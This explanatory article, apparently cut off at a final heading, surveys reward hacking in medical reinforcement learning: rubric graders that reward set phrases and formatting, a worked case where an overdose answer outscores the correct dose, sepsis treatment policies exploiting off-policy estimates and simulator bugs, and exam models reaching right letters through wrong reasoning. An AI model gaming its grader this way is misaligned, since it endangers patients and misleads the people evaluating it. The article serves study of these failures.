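# Reward hacking when reinforcement learning is applied to medicine and other expert fields

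## What is reward hacking, and what is medical AI rewarded for?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system that learns by trial and error raises the score its developers gave it in a way that doesn't help, or even harms, the goal the score stands for. In medicine the goal is a patient's health, which no training program can measure directly. Developers therefore use substitutes, called proxy rewards: whether the patient in a hospital record survived, whether an exam answer matches the key, how closely a report resembles the one a radiologist wrote, or how many items another AI model ticks on a checklist.

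### How the training works

The training method is reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies of its use in treatment planning and defines its basic terms. The state is the situation the system faces, such as a patient's vital signs and laboratory values. The action is what the system chooses, such as a dose. The reward is a number the system receives after the action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

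With a language model the state is the question, the action is the answer, and the policy is the model itself. Many developers train such models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, set out how it works. The model writes a group of answers to one question (16 in their runs), and a reward function scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for every answer:

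advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much a single update can change the policy, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference model.

Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only an answer's score relative to the others matters. The reason the best answer scored 0.6 doesn't affect the calculation. If it scored 0.6 because it contained a phrase that the scoring program happens to reward, training reinforces that phrase as strongly as it would have reinforced a correct diagnosis.

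### What counts as reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of reward hacking. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

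Reward hacking is also called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This term is slightly wider, since it also covers agents that exploit bugs in a simulator, but for a medical model with a written reward the two terms mean the same thing. Krakovna and colleagues locate the fault in the specification, not in the learning algorithm. Better algorithms can therefore make the problem worse, because a strong optimizer may find a loophole that a weak one would have missed.

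The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take a proxy reward and a true reward, and write J for the total reward a policy can expect under each. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the actual result worse. In the boat race, π is finishing the course and π′ is circling the lagoon.

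This condition is very hard to escape. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two different sets of weights will nearly always rank some pair of policies differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, which either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or do not rank them at all. Useful unhackable proxies do exist if the choice is restricted to a finite list of policies. They concede that their definition is conservative, because a proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training never makes that change. They also cite an experimental study in which researchers built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward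 hacking in five.

A later definition is easier to apply to medicine. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a baseline policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse than the baseline on the true reward. Medicine usually has a baseline, either the care that doctors already give or the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. Neither definition requires intent, so a policy can hack its reward without containing anything that resembles a plan to do so.

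### One chest X-ray, four ways to get it wrong

Other failures look much like reward hacking from the outside. Suppose a program examines the chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and reports that the lungs are clear.

The model may have missed the shadow simply because the shadow is faint and the model is not good enough to detect it. In that case the score matches the goal, since the report earns a low score and further training discourages the error.

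Apparent reward hacking in medical AI may be shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. The standard medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* to test how well image classifiers worked across hospital systems. Such a classifier can learn to recognize which hospital took the image. If one hospital has many pneumonia patients and another has few, the hospital helps predict the diagnosis, and using it during training is rewarded because it produces correct answers. That shortcut can fail at other hospitals. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects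 shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospital systems. The gap was the same when models were trained instead on a second dataset, which had seemed safer because it came from a single region.

The failure may instead be reward hacking. Suppose developers used reinforcement learning to train the program to write whole reports, and scored each report by how much wording it shared with a radiologist's. Most films are largely normal, and even a report on a pneumonia patient will have ordinary sentences about the heart and ribs. A stock paragraph about clear lungs would therefore score fairly well on nearly every film. The reports would already be bad on the training films from the home hospital, despite their good scores. A radiologist who read a few dozen high-scoring reports would notice this problem, but would not notice the shortcut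 that way.

The remaining possibility is reward-seeking, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model would write the stock paragraph because it expected the grader to reward it. Reward hacking does not require a model to represent its grader, and the boat did not need to. Reward-seeking also does not always produce hacking, because a reward-seeking model will write excellent reports as long as the grader rewards only excellent reports. To test whether a model is reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues change what it believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour follows.

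These categories overlap, and Højmark and colleagues group the pneumonia classifier with the reward-seeker as systems that give right outputs for wrong reasons. The distinctions matter mostly because the problems need different remedies. More training may correct an honest mistake, testing on X-rays from other hospitals will expose a shortcut, and a hacked reward needs to be replaced. Reward-seeking is harder to fix because a better reward improves the model's behaviour where it expects to be graded but may not improve it elsewhere.

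### What medical systems are scored on

Four kinds of proxy reward cover most of the work in medicine.

| Proxy reward | What the score counts | What people want | Where the two can part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or physiology in hospital records | Whether the patient lived, or whether measurements such as blood pressure improved | A better outcome because of the treatment, at a cost the patient can bear | Patients live or die for reasons unrelated to the treatment; side effects and quality of life may not count |
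| Exam answers | Whether the final answer matches the key | Sound clinical reasoning | A guess, or bad reasoning that lands on the right letter, earns full marks |
| Similarity to a reference report or answer | How closely the text resembles one an expert wrote | A true and complete account of this patient | A wrong report can share most of its content with a right one; a sound answer that takes another route loses marks |
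| A rubric marked by an AI grader | The weighted share of checklist items the grader accepts as met | An answer that helps the person who asked | The grader can misjudge, the checklist can leave out what matters, and easy items can outweigh a missed decision |

Survival seems the least doubtful of these, and systems that recommend treatment, for example in sepsis, usually use it. Frommeyer and colleagues object that a treatment plan also has to be tolerable, affordable and possible to stick to, and that what helps this week can work against remission later. They also name reward hacking as a separate risk, because a badly posed reward function can let a system accumulate reward in physically nonsensical ways.

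Exam answers provide what researchers call verifiable rewards, because a simple program can compare the final answer with a known correct one. Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to score mathematics, coding and logic, and avoided AI graders for those tasks because they had observed that models learn to exploit such graders in large training runs. For general questions, they needed a learned model of human preference, but they used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage because longer use risked reward hacking. Verifiable rewards have a different weakness, which the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out: a right-or-wrong mark carries no information about the reasoning behind the answer.

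Rewarding similarity to a reference answer requires only an expert's text, with no multiple-choice key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one version of this method as a point of comparison. An AI model scores the new answer from 1 to 10 after reading it alongside the reference.

### The rubric reward, and a worked example

Most questions that patients ask have no answer key. When a mother describes her child's rash, a good reply has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and two good replies may have almost no sentences in common. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) say that medicine lacks the simple check that mathematics has because answers must combine these qualities. An older solution is to train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. According to Gunjal and colleagues,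 such models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

A rubric breaks the judgment up. It is a list of criteria for one particular question, each with a weight, and an AI grader decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, "matches the key".

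Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for the following question. A man of 50 weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, then explains that doctors begin with a partial correction, and recommends about 150 mEq. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq over four hours, 4 for explaining why the correction is only partial, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's own values and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. That makes 22. (A seventh item takes off one point for giving the full amount without a warning. It does not apply to the answers below.)

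A short answer might be, "Give about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, then repeat the blood gas." It meets one criterion, so its reward is 5 ÷ 22, or 0.23. A long answer might state the formula, work through the multiplication, repeat the patient's values, interpret the base deficit, explain why one should correct only part of it at first, and then recommend 500 mEq. It meets every criterion except the dose, so its reward is 17 ÷ 22, or 0.77. The question was about the dose, and by the reference answer the short reply is right and the long one is more than three times too high, yet GRPO would reinforce the long one. Adding up points for each criterion is enough to cause the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition.

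The exact weights matter less than one might hope. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They reworded the pitfalls so that avoiding one earns credit. With these weights, the two answers score 0.36 and 0.81. The team also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single overall mark. This worked somewhat better than the weighted sum, which they call potentially brittle. Mahmoud and colleagues instead use negative weights for undesirable features and give credit for each one the answer avoids.

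There is decent evidence that rubrics teach models something. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 held-out medical conversations. The model scored 23.9 percent when it was rewarded with a plain mark from 1 to 10, and 31.7 percent when it was marked against a reference answer. With rubrics that an AI model had derived from reference answers, it scored 35.9 percent, about the same as the 34.8 percent with rubrics written by humans. But the test conversations came from a benchmark that also grades by rubric, so part of the gain may be skill at being graded this way. Better evidence comes from a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method beat the plain mark by up to 7 percent in relative terms.

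### HealthBench and RubricHub

The benchmark in that experiment was HealthBench, the usual one for medical chat models. Gunjal and colleagues describe it as 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 clinician-written criteria, with a GPT-4 model as the grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores its two types of criteria separately. Some are specific to a single conversation, and the paper calls the score on these "rubric coverage". The others are consensus criteria from practicing clinicians on whether the reply gets the decision right for this user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. The paper calls the score on these "appropriateness". HealthBench is mainly a test, but researchers also train on it. For the comparison above, Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and drew their training prompts from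 the rest.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set of about 110,000 questions, 27.1 percent of them medical, each with a rubric written by AI models. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each draft criteria from the question and a reference answer, and another step merges the drafts. A model then compares two high-scoring answers and adds harder criteria meant to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average.

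In one of the published samples, a patient has had ankle surgery, the cast is off, and the foot turns red whenever it touches the floor. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Many are sensible, such as the 10 points for listing the warning signs that need urgent care and the 9 for telling the patient to inform the surgeon. But an answer also gets 10 points for containing the exact phrase "dependent rubor" with a definition, 8 for a disclaimer that includes the words "I am an AI assistant", and 9 for setting out the warnings as a numbered list with bold headings. Five such criteria, each tied to a set phrase, a heading or a layout, are worth 42 points in total, or 18 percent of the rubric. Two separate 10-point items also reward the same explanation, that gravity makes blood pool in the foot, although the dataset's guidelines call for criteria that do not overlap. A language model can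 easily name a term and format a list, but neither helps the patient decide whether to call the surgeon.

Li and colleagues train only on criteria with positive weights. Adding penalties lowered their model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to graders being less accurate on negative criteria. Without penalties, however, an answer loses no points for a needless or risky addition unless a positive criterion rules it out. With a first round of ordinary fine-tuning on selected answers, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, a far larger system.

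Other groups quickly adopted the dataset. *RISE-RL* (2026) trains on 29,681 of its health prompts, using a grader that judges each criterion separately and never sees a reference answer. Mahmoud and colleagues pair their medical questions with the dataset's rubrics, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses its medical portion. The last two study reward hacking directly, so much of the evidence on how medical rubrics fail comes from a single collection written by AI models. Rubrics written by doctors might fail differently.

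## What goes wrong when a treatment policy is rewarded for survival?

Survival looks harder to game than a checklist because no grader has to judge it. The standard test case is sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Besides antibiotics, doctors in intensive care give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, and too much fluid can build up in the tissues and damage them. Guidelines don't settle the right dose for a particular patient. But hospitals have records of the doses thousands of patients received and their outcomes, and researchers can use reinforcement learning to search those records for a better policy.

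### The AI Clinician

The 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* describes the system that most later work copies or criticises. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a single teaching hospital. They divided each patient's record into 4-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, and the group a patient fell into at each step was the state. The action was one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each was none, and the other four were the quartiles of the doses doctors had given. The reward was zero until the record ended, then +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not.

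To train the system without treating anyone, the team counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each dose. They used these counts to simulate a patient and computed the policy with the highest expected reward in the simulation. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17 percent of the time, while the policy recommended them 30 percent of the time. On the scale from −100 to +100, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9.

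The figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what doctors did to estimate how well a new policy would do. Much of the trouble with survival rewards starts with this method.

### Too little treatment, and too much

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, applied a standard algorithm to data from 19,275 sepsis patients. They used the same 25 doses and a reward for survival at the end. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, as measured by SOFA, a scale of organ failure.

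Doctors treat nearly all very sick patients aggressively, and many of these patients die anyway. The records therefore link aggressive treatment with death, and they contain almost no very sick patients who went without it. Because aggressive treatment has poor recorded results and the alternative has hardly been tried, an algorithm can easily prefer to withhold it, even though this makes little clinical sense.

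Another policy erred in the opposite direction. When its only decision was whether to intubate (put a breathing tube into the windpipe), it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. The overuse disappeared after the team added fluids and vasopressors as options.

The recommendations also depended on seemingly minor modeling choices. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 percent. All of these policies came from the same records and reward, and at most one of them can be the best.

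### Why "never treat" can come out best

A good evaluation would catch such policies before anyone used them. The usual method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Write π_e for the policy under evaluation, π_b for the doctors' behaviour, R for a patient's total reward and N for the number of patients. Then

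weight of a patient = product over all steps of [π_e(action | state) ÷ π_b(action | state)]

estimated value = (1 ÷ N) × sum over patients of (weight × R)

A patient gets more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than doctors to choose the treatments that patient received. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimates less variable but adds some bias.

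Most learned policies recommend one dose in each state, so π_e is either 1 or 0. If the clinician's dose differs from the policy's even once, the whole product becomes zero and the patient drops out of the estimate.

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients that don't show how sick each one was. One hundred had mild illness and received no drugs, and 5 of them died. The other hundred had severe illness and received drugs, and 40 died. Overall mortality was 22.5 percent. In the records, doctors withheld drugs from half of all patients, so an evaluation of the policy "never treat" gives each untreated patient a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0 ÷ 0.5 = 0. Only the mild cases count, so the estimated mortality is 5 percent. This implies that withdrawing treatment from everybody would prevent more than three-quarters of deaths. In reality, the severe cases would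 go untreated too, and presumably more than 40 of them would die.

Recording severity would reveal the problem but not solve it. This hospital treated every severely ill patient, so its records contain no information about what would happen to such a patient without treatment.

The same thing happened with real data. With one weighted estimator, Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors' and the learned one. A second estimator, which also uses a model of the reward, favoured the learned policy. But the model overestimates the reward, which carries over to the estimator, and the estimates varied too widely to show which policy was better.

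The underlying difficulty is that few patients count toward the estimate of a policy's performance. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match the policy at all 13 steps of an average stay. The test set had 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with about two days for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check how many patients an estimate is based on, and to keep to policies that resemble what doctors already do.

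Simulated patients avoid this loss of data, but they can be far too healthy. The team's algorithm shrank rewards by 5 percent for every step of delay, which makes it possible to turn a policy's value into a death rate:

value ≈ 0.95^(steps in the stay) × (100 × share who survive − 100 × share who die)

With stays of 13 steps and the actual mortality of 21 percent, the calculated value is about 30, which matches the estimate for the doctors. With no deaths, it is about 51. The learned policy's estimated value in the simulation was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays roughly half their usual length.

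The AI Clinician's values can be converted to mortality in a similar way. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives its discount as 0.99 per step. If stays lasted about 14 steps, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17 percent, close to the 16.4 percent recorded in that database. The policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to between 1 and 2 percent. This calculation is rough, but a drop of that size would be very surprising in a disease where, as Komorowski and colleagues note, a decade or more of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce deaths.

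In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician by Russell Jeter and colleagues, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the method evaluates such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy doesn't benefit from the same effect, because it would then mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also pointed out that Jeter's group had built its model from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

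The second point is fair, and it limits what the critique can show about the original system. The first point is weaker. It shows that the policy doesn't amount to "never treat", but the estimate for the policy still depends on the patients whose doctors happened to agree with it, and those patients may not resemble the rest.

As a simpler check, developers often plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses match, and the AI Clinician's developers presented this pattern as further validation. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U shape from their own learned policy, a policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive much larger doses and die more often, and most of the doses a policy can recommend are tiny by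 comparison. The gap therefore mainly measures how much of the drug the patient received, which reflects how sick the patient was.

### Reading one patient at a time

If summary statistics can make a bad policy look good, another option is to look at individual patients. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a procedure for this in *Trajectory Inspection* and applied it to the AI Clinician, which they rebuilt from its public code using 20,090 admissions. They first flagged as suspicious any states where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and any patients whose predicted outcome in the simulation was far better than their real one. They then simulated several courses of treatment for each chosen patient and compared these with the medical record, including the doctors' notes.

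One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml plus a vasopressor. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were by then giving her drugs to remove fluid, so following the policy would probably have increased her risk.

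The recommendation rested on very little evidence. The state appeared 632 times in the training data, and doctors had chosen the policy's larger dose only six times. All six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the usual 30 ml, 148 survived and 13 died. If both doses were equally safe, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time. Even if the larger dose doubled the risk of death, all six would survive about a third of the time.

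This kind of error is likely because the algorithm picks the dose with the highest estimated value in each state, and an estimate from six patients is much more likely to be far too high than one from 161. The developers had removed doses that appeared fewer than five times in a state, and in their reply to Jeter they wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest decisions doctors almost never made. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended dose. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5 percent or fewer had received it.

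Ji and colleagues then looked at the 100 states where doctors had chosen the policy's dose least often. These made up about a quarter of the training data. The recommended dose had an average of 6.4 observations per state, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' usual one. In 99 of these states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49.

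The simulated patients also often left intensive care while still on vasopressors, whereas doctors wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge. Among simulated courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 percent ended on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9 percent in the training records. Ji and colleagues suggest two causes. Each 4-hour step stores only the highest dose, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step appears to leave on it. The records also stop after 20 steps, and the code then treats every remaining patient as having reached a final outcome, including those still receiving intensive treatment. The simulation therefore learns that a critically ill patient may leave at any step, often alive.

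The AI Clinician's developers had found their simulation very accurate. It predicted 22.47 percent mortality when the true figure was 22.5 percent, and an average stay of 14.51 steps when the data gave 14.42. But when Ji and colleagues plotted the full distribution of stay lengths, they found that the simulation produced far too many short stays. The number of simulated stays fell steadily as length increased, whereas in the real data it rose to a peak before falling.

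The second patient had collapsed from the effects of advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort care, and he died. In every simulated course, he received modest doses of fluid and vasopressor and was alive after 90 days. The simulation could not account for the tumour because the state had no variable for it. Two records cannot show how often such errors occur, but by reading them the team learned what to count across the whole dataset.

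### Is this reward hacking?

In the boat race, the game awarded points according to its rules, but the rules rewarded the wrong thing. In sepsis, a reward of +100 when the patient survives seems reasonable. But the policy is trained to increase an estimate of that reward, calculated from old records, rather than to treat real patients and learn from whether they survive. It can raise the estimate by choosing doses for which the estimate is too high.

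Many researchers would call this extrapolation error or confounding and use "reward hacking" only for badly written rewards. Riachi and colleagues tie the term to misspecified rewards and discuss missing data separately. The distinction is useful in practice because rewriting the reward would not add the patients missing from the data.

But if the proxy reward is the number that training raises, the estimate is the proxy, and a policy that raises the estimate while making patients worse off meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The premature discharges come especially close to the simulator exploits that count as specification gaming. The simulator here is a model of patients, and a bug in it allows patients to be discharged from intensive care while still on vasopressors.

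Nobody has shown that patients treated by the AI Clinician would do worse than patients treated by doctors, so one part of the definition of reward hacking remains unproven. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage is unreliable and some of its recommendations look dangerous. These are reason enough not to use it, but they don't establish how much harm it would do.

The survival reward also gives no credit for a comfortable death when treatment can no longer help, as with the lung cancer patient. Riachi and colleagues add that a reward with only two values cannot express secondary goals such as a shorter stay or lower costs. They also describe a hypothetical policy that orders tests and earns less when results are bad. It could improve its score by not ordering the blood test that would reveal a worsening infection.

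### Survival or physiology?

Researchers disagree about whether to replace survival with measurements taken during treatment, such as blood pressure or organ function. Jeter's group wanted the reward to reflect short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defended survival at 90 days as the outcome that matters to patients. They cited trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could worsen later survival, and noted that senior doctors often warn junior ones against "making the numbers look good".

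Riachi and colleagues note that survival rewards are simpler and harder to misspecify, but give only one signal at the end of a long series of decisions. Learning which decision mattered therefore takes more data, and estimates of the policy's value become noisier. They also discuss an earlier sepsis policy whose reward penalised high and rising SOFA scores. It recommended lower doses for severely ill patients, as Gottesman and colleagues also found with a reward for survival alone. Since both kinds of reward produced the same failure, the gap in the records is the more likely cause.

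Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue against using survival as the reward. A robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care, so a policy rewarded only at the end can learn to associate the wrong doses with survival or death, an error they call "superstitious learning". They also object to counting deaths long after discharge, because a policy penalised for a death 60 days later might learn that stabilising the patient and sending them home was a mistake.

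Physiological rewards can also favor keeping patients stable over helping them recover. Suppose a policy earns one point for every hour that mean blood pressure stays between 70 and 80. A patient who recovers and leaves after 12 hours is worth 12 points, while one who spends two days in intensive care with drugs holding the pressure steady is worth 48. Xu and colleagues report this kind of reward hacking in rewards that combine survival with physiological bonuses, where the policy collects points for keeping patients stable without helping them recover. Their evidence is indirect, since they infer the hacking from low estimated values and from how the rewards correlate with outcomes and efficiency in past records, and did not observe a policy holding patients back.

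Their remedy, medR, pays for change instead of for a steady state:

reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × cost of the dose

Φ is a health score computed by code that a language model writes, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how heavily doses count. The score gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on. The intermediate scores largely cancel out over a whole stay, so holding a patient steady earns no reward.

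Riachi and colleagues explain an older theorem showing that adding such a difference to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But medR removes survival from the reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy keeps the most patients alive. Whether it does depends on how well Φ measures health. The formula also rewards an improvement once but penalizes drug use at every step. If λ is too large, the highest-scoring policy could give very little to a very sick patient who needs days of vasopressors. Xu and colleagues count their policy's lower doses as an advantage, but given the history of undertreatment, someone should check those doses specifically for the sickest patients.

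medR's reported gains are hard to interpret. On sepsis, its best policy scored −12.4, a policy trained on SOFA scores −13.1, one trained on survival alone −45.3, and the doctors −54.5. These scores were estimated by importance weighting, using a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. They show how well each policy does on that function, and there is no reason to expect a policy trained on survival to do well on it. The two policies differed much less on a measure that doesn't depend on the function. Among patients who survived, medR's policy matched the doctors' choice at 27.7 percent of steps, and the survival policy at 25.4 percent.

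Another approach is to learn the reward from what doctors wrote. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 (a rapid, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). They trained a reward function on pairs of patients to score the better course higher. This separates patients who would get the same survival reward, such as someone who goes home well and someone who leaves dependent on a ventilator. On 150 summaries that doctors also graded, the language model agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

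The resulting policy did about as well as a survival-trained one on mortality and better on measures of recovery, such as days without organ support. But Tan and colleagues judged it by checking whether patients did worse the more their doctors departed from its recommendations, which is close to the U-shaped plot. They improved on the plot by adjusting for age, organ failure and several other signs of severity, and a random policy showed only weak or inconsistent links with outcomes. They did not report the result for a policy that never treats, which would have been a more telling comparison. They also found that patients whose doctors departed further from the policy received more drugs, but this is nearly true by definition when the policy favours low doses.

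A different reward may not help if the records contain too little information about the effects of treatment. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how sick each would be 6 to 18 hours later. The models did almost as well without the doses as with them, and shuffling the doses among patients made little difference. Doctors did vary in what they gave, but this variation was barely visible in the outcomes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might find an effect that theirs missed. If the records show no such effect, however, a policy can't learn from them which dose is better, whether it is rewarded for survival or physiology.

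### Where sepsis policies stand

Researchers have judged all the policies described here on past records. In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues called their system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and said it needed prospective testing, on new patients as they arrive. Newer work has improved the rewards but still lacks this testing. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) learned a reward by ranking doctors' decisions and reported estimated mortality 19.6 percent below that of the best competing method, again from past records. Both 2026 papers on rewards say that prospective validation must come before clinical use, and Tan and colleagues suggest starting with a silent deployment, where the system runs during care without influencing it.

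*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians respond to recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician. It notes that treatment decisions clearly affect outcomes on average, but sepsis is so complex that their effect on one patient is largely unknowable, which limits what any doctor can check at the bedside. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested critical care physicians on patient cases and used experts' ratings of each possible combination of treatments to decide which was best. This design can show whether advice moves doctors toward the treatments experts prefer, but not whether more patients survive.

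## How are exam scores and radiology report scores gamed?

In sepsis, developers have to estimate the reward from old records, and that estimate causes much of the trouble. When a language model answers exam questions or drafts X-ray reports, a program computes the reward directly by comparing the text with an answer key or a radiologist's report. But the program checks only part of the text, so the rest can get worse without lowering the score.

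### The right letter for the wrong reason

On a multiple-choice exam, the grading program checks only the letter of the chosen answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and guesses. If GRPO samples 16 answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75^16, or 99 percent. In a typical group, four guesses are right, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct guess has an advantage of about +1.7, and training makes all of its text more likely, including the reasoning before the letter. By contrast, a guess at a mathematics problem with a numerical answer would almost never be rewarded.

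Luck alone does limited damage, because it helps good and bad reasoning equally and its effects largely cancel over thousands of questions. Bad reasoning that picks the right answer more often than chance is a bigger problem. For example, a model might pick whichever drug usually appears near the words "chest pain", and when that drug is correct, the model gets the same reward as it would for sound clinical reasoning.

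*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of its model's answers as a sign of emerging reasoning. The model has to choose which drug, besides aspirin, to give a 65-year-old man with acute chest pain, hypertension and asthma. It correctly picks clopidogrel and earns full marks, but its reasoning adds that he should get beta-blockers and never mentions his asthma, which some beta-blockers can make dangerously worse. Later in training, the model again earns full marks for clopidogrel, with a shorter explanation that partly bases the choice on the man's ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat), even though it is normal and has no bearing on the choice.

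In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone. They found that it could choose the correct answer through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, a problem they call "false positive verification". They don't say how often this happened.

### Gaming the answer format

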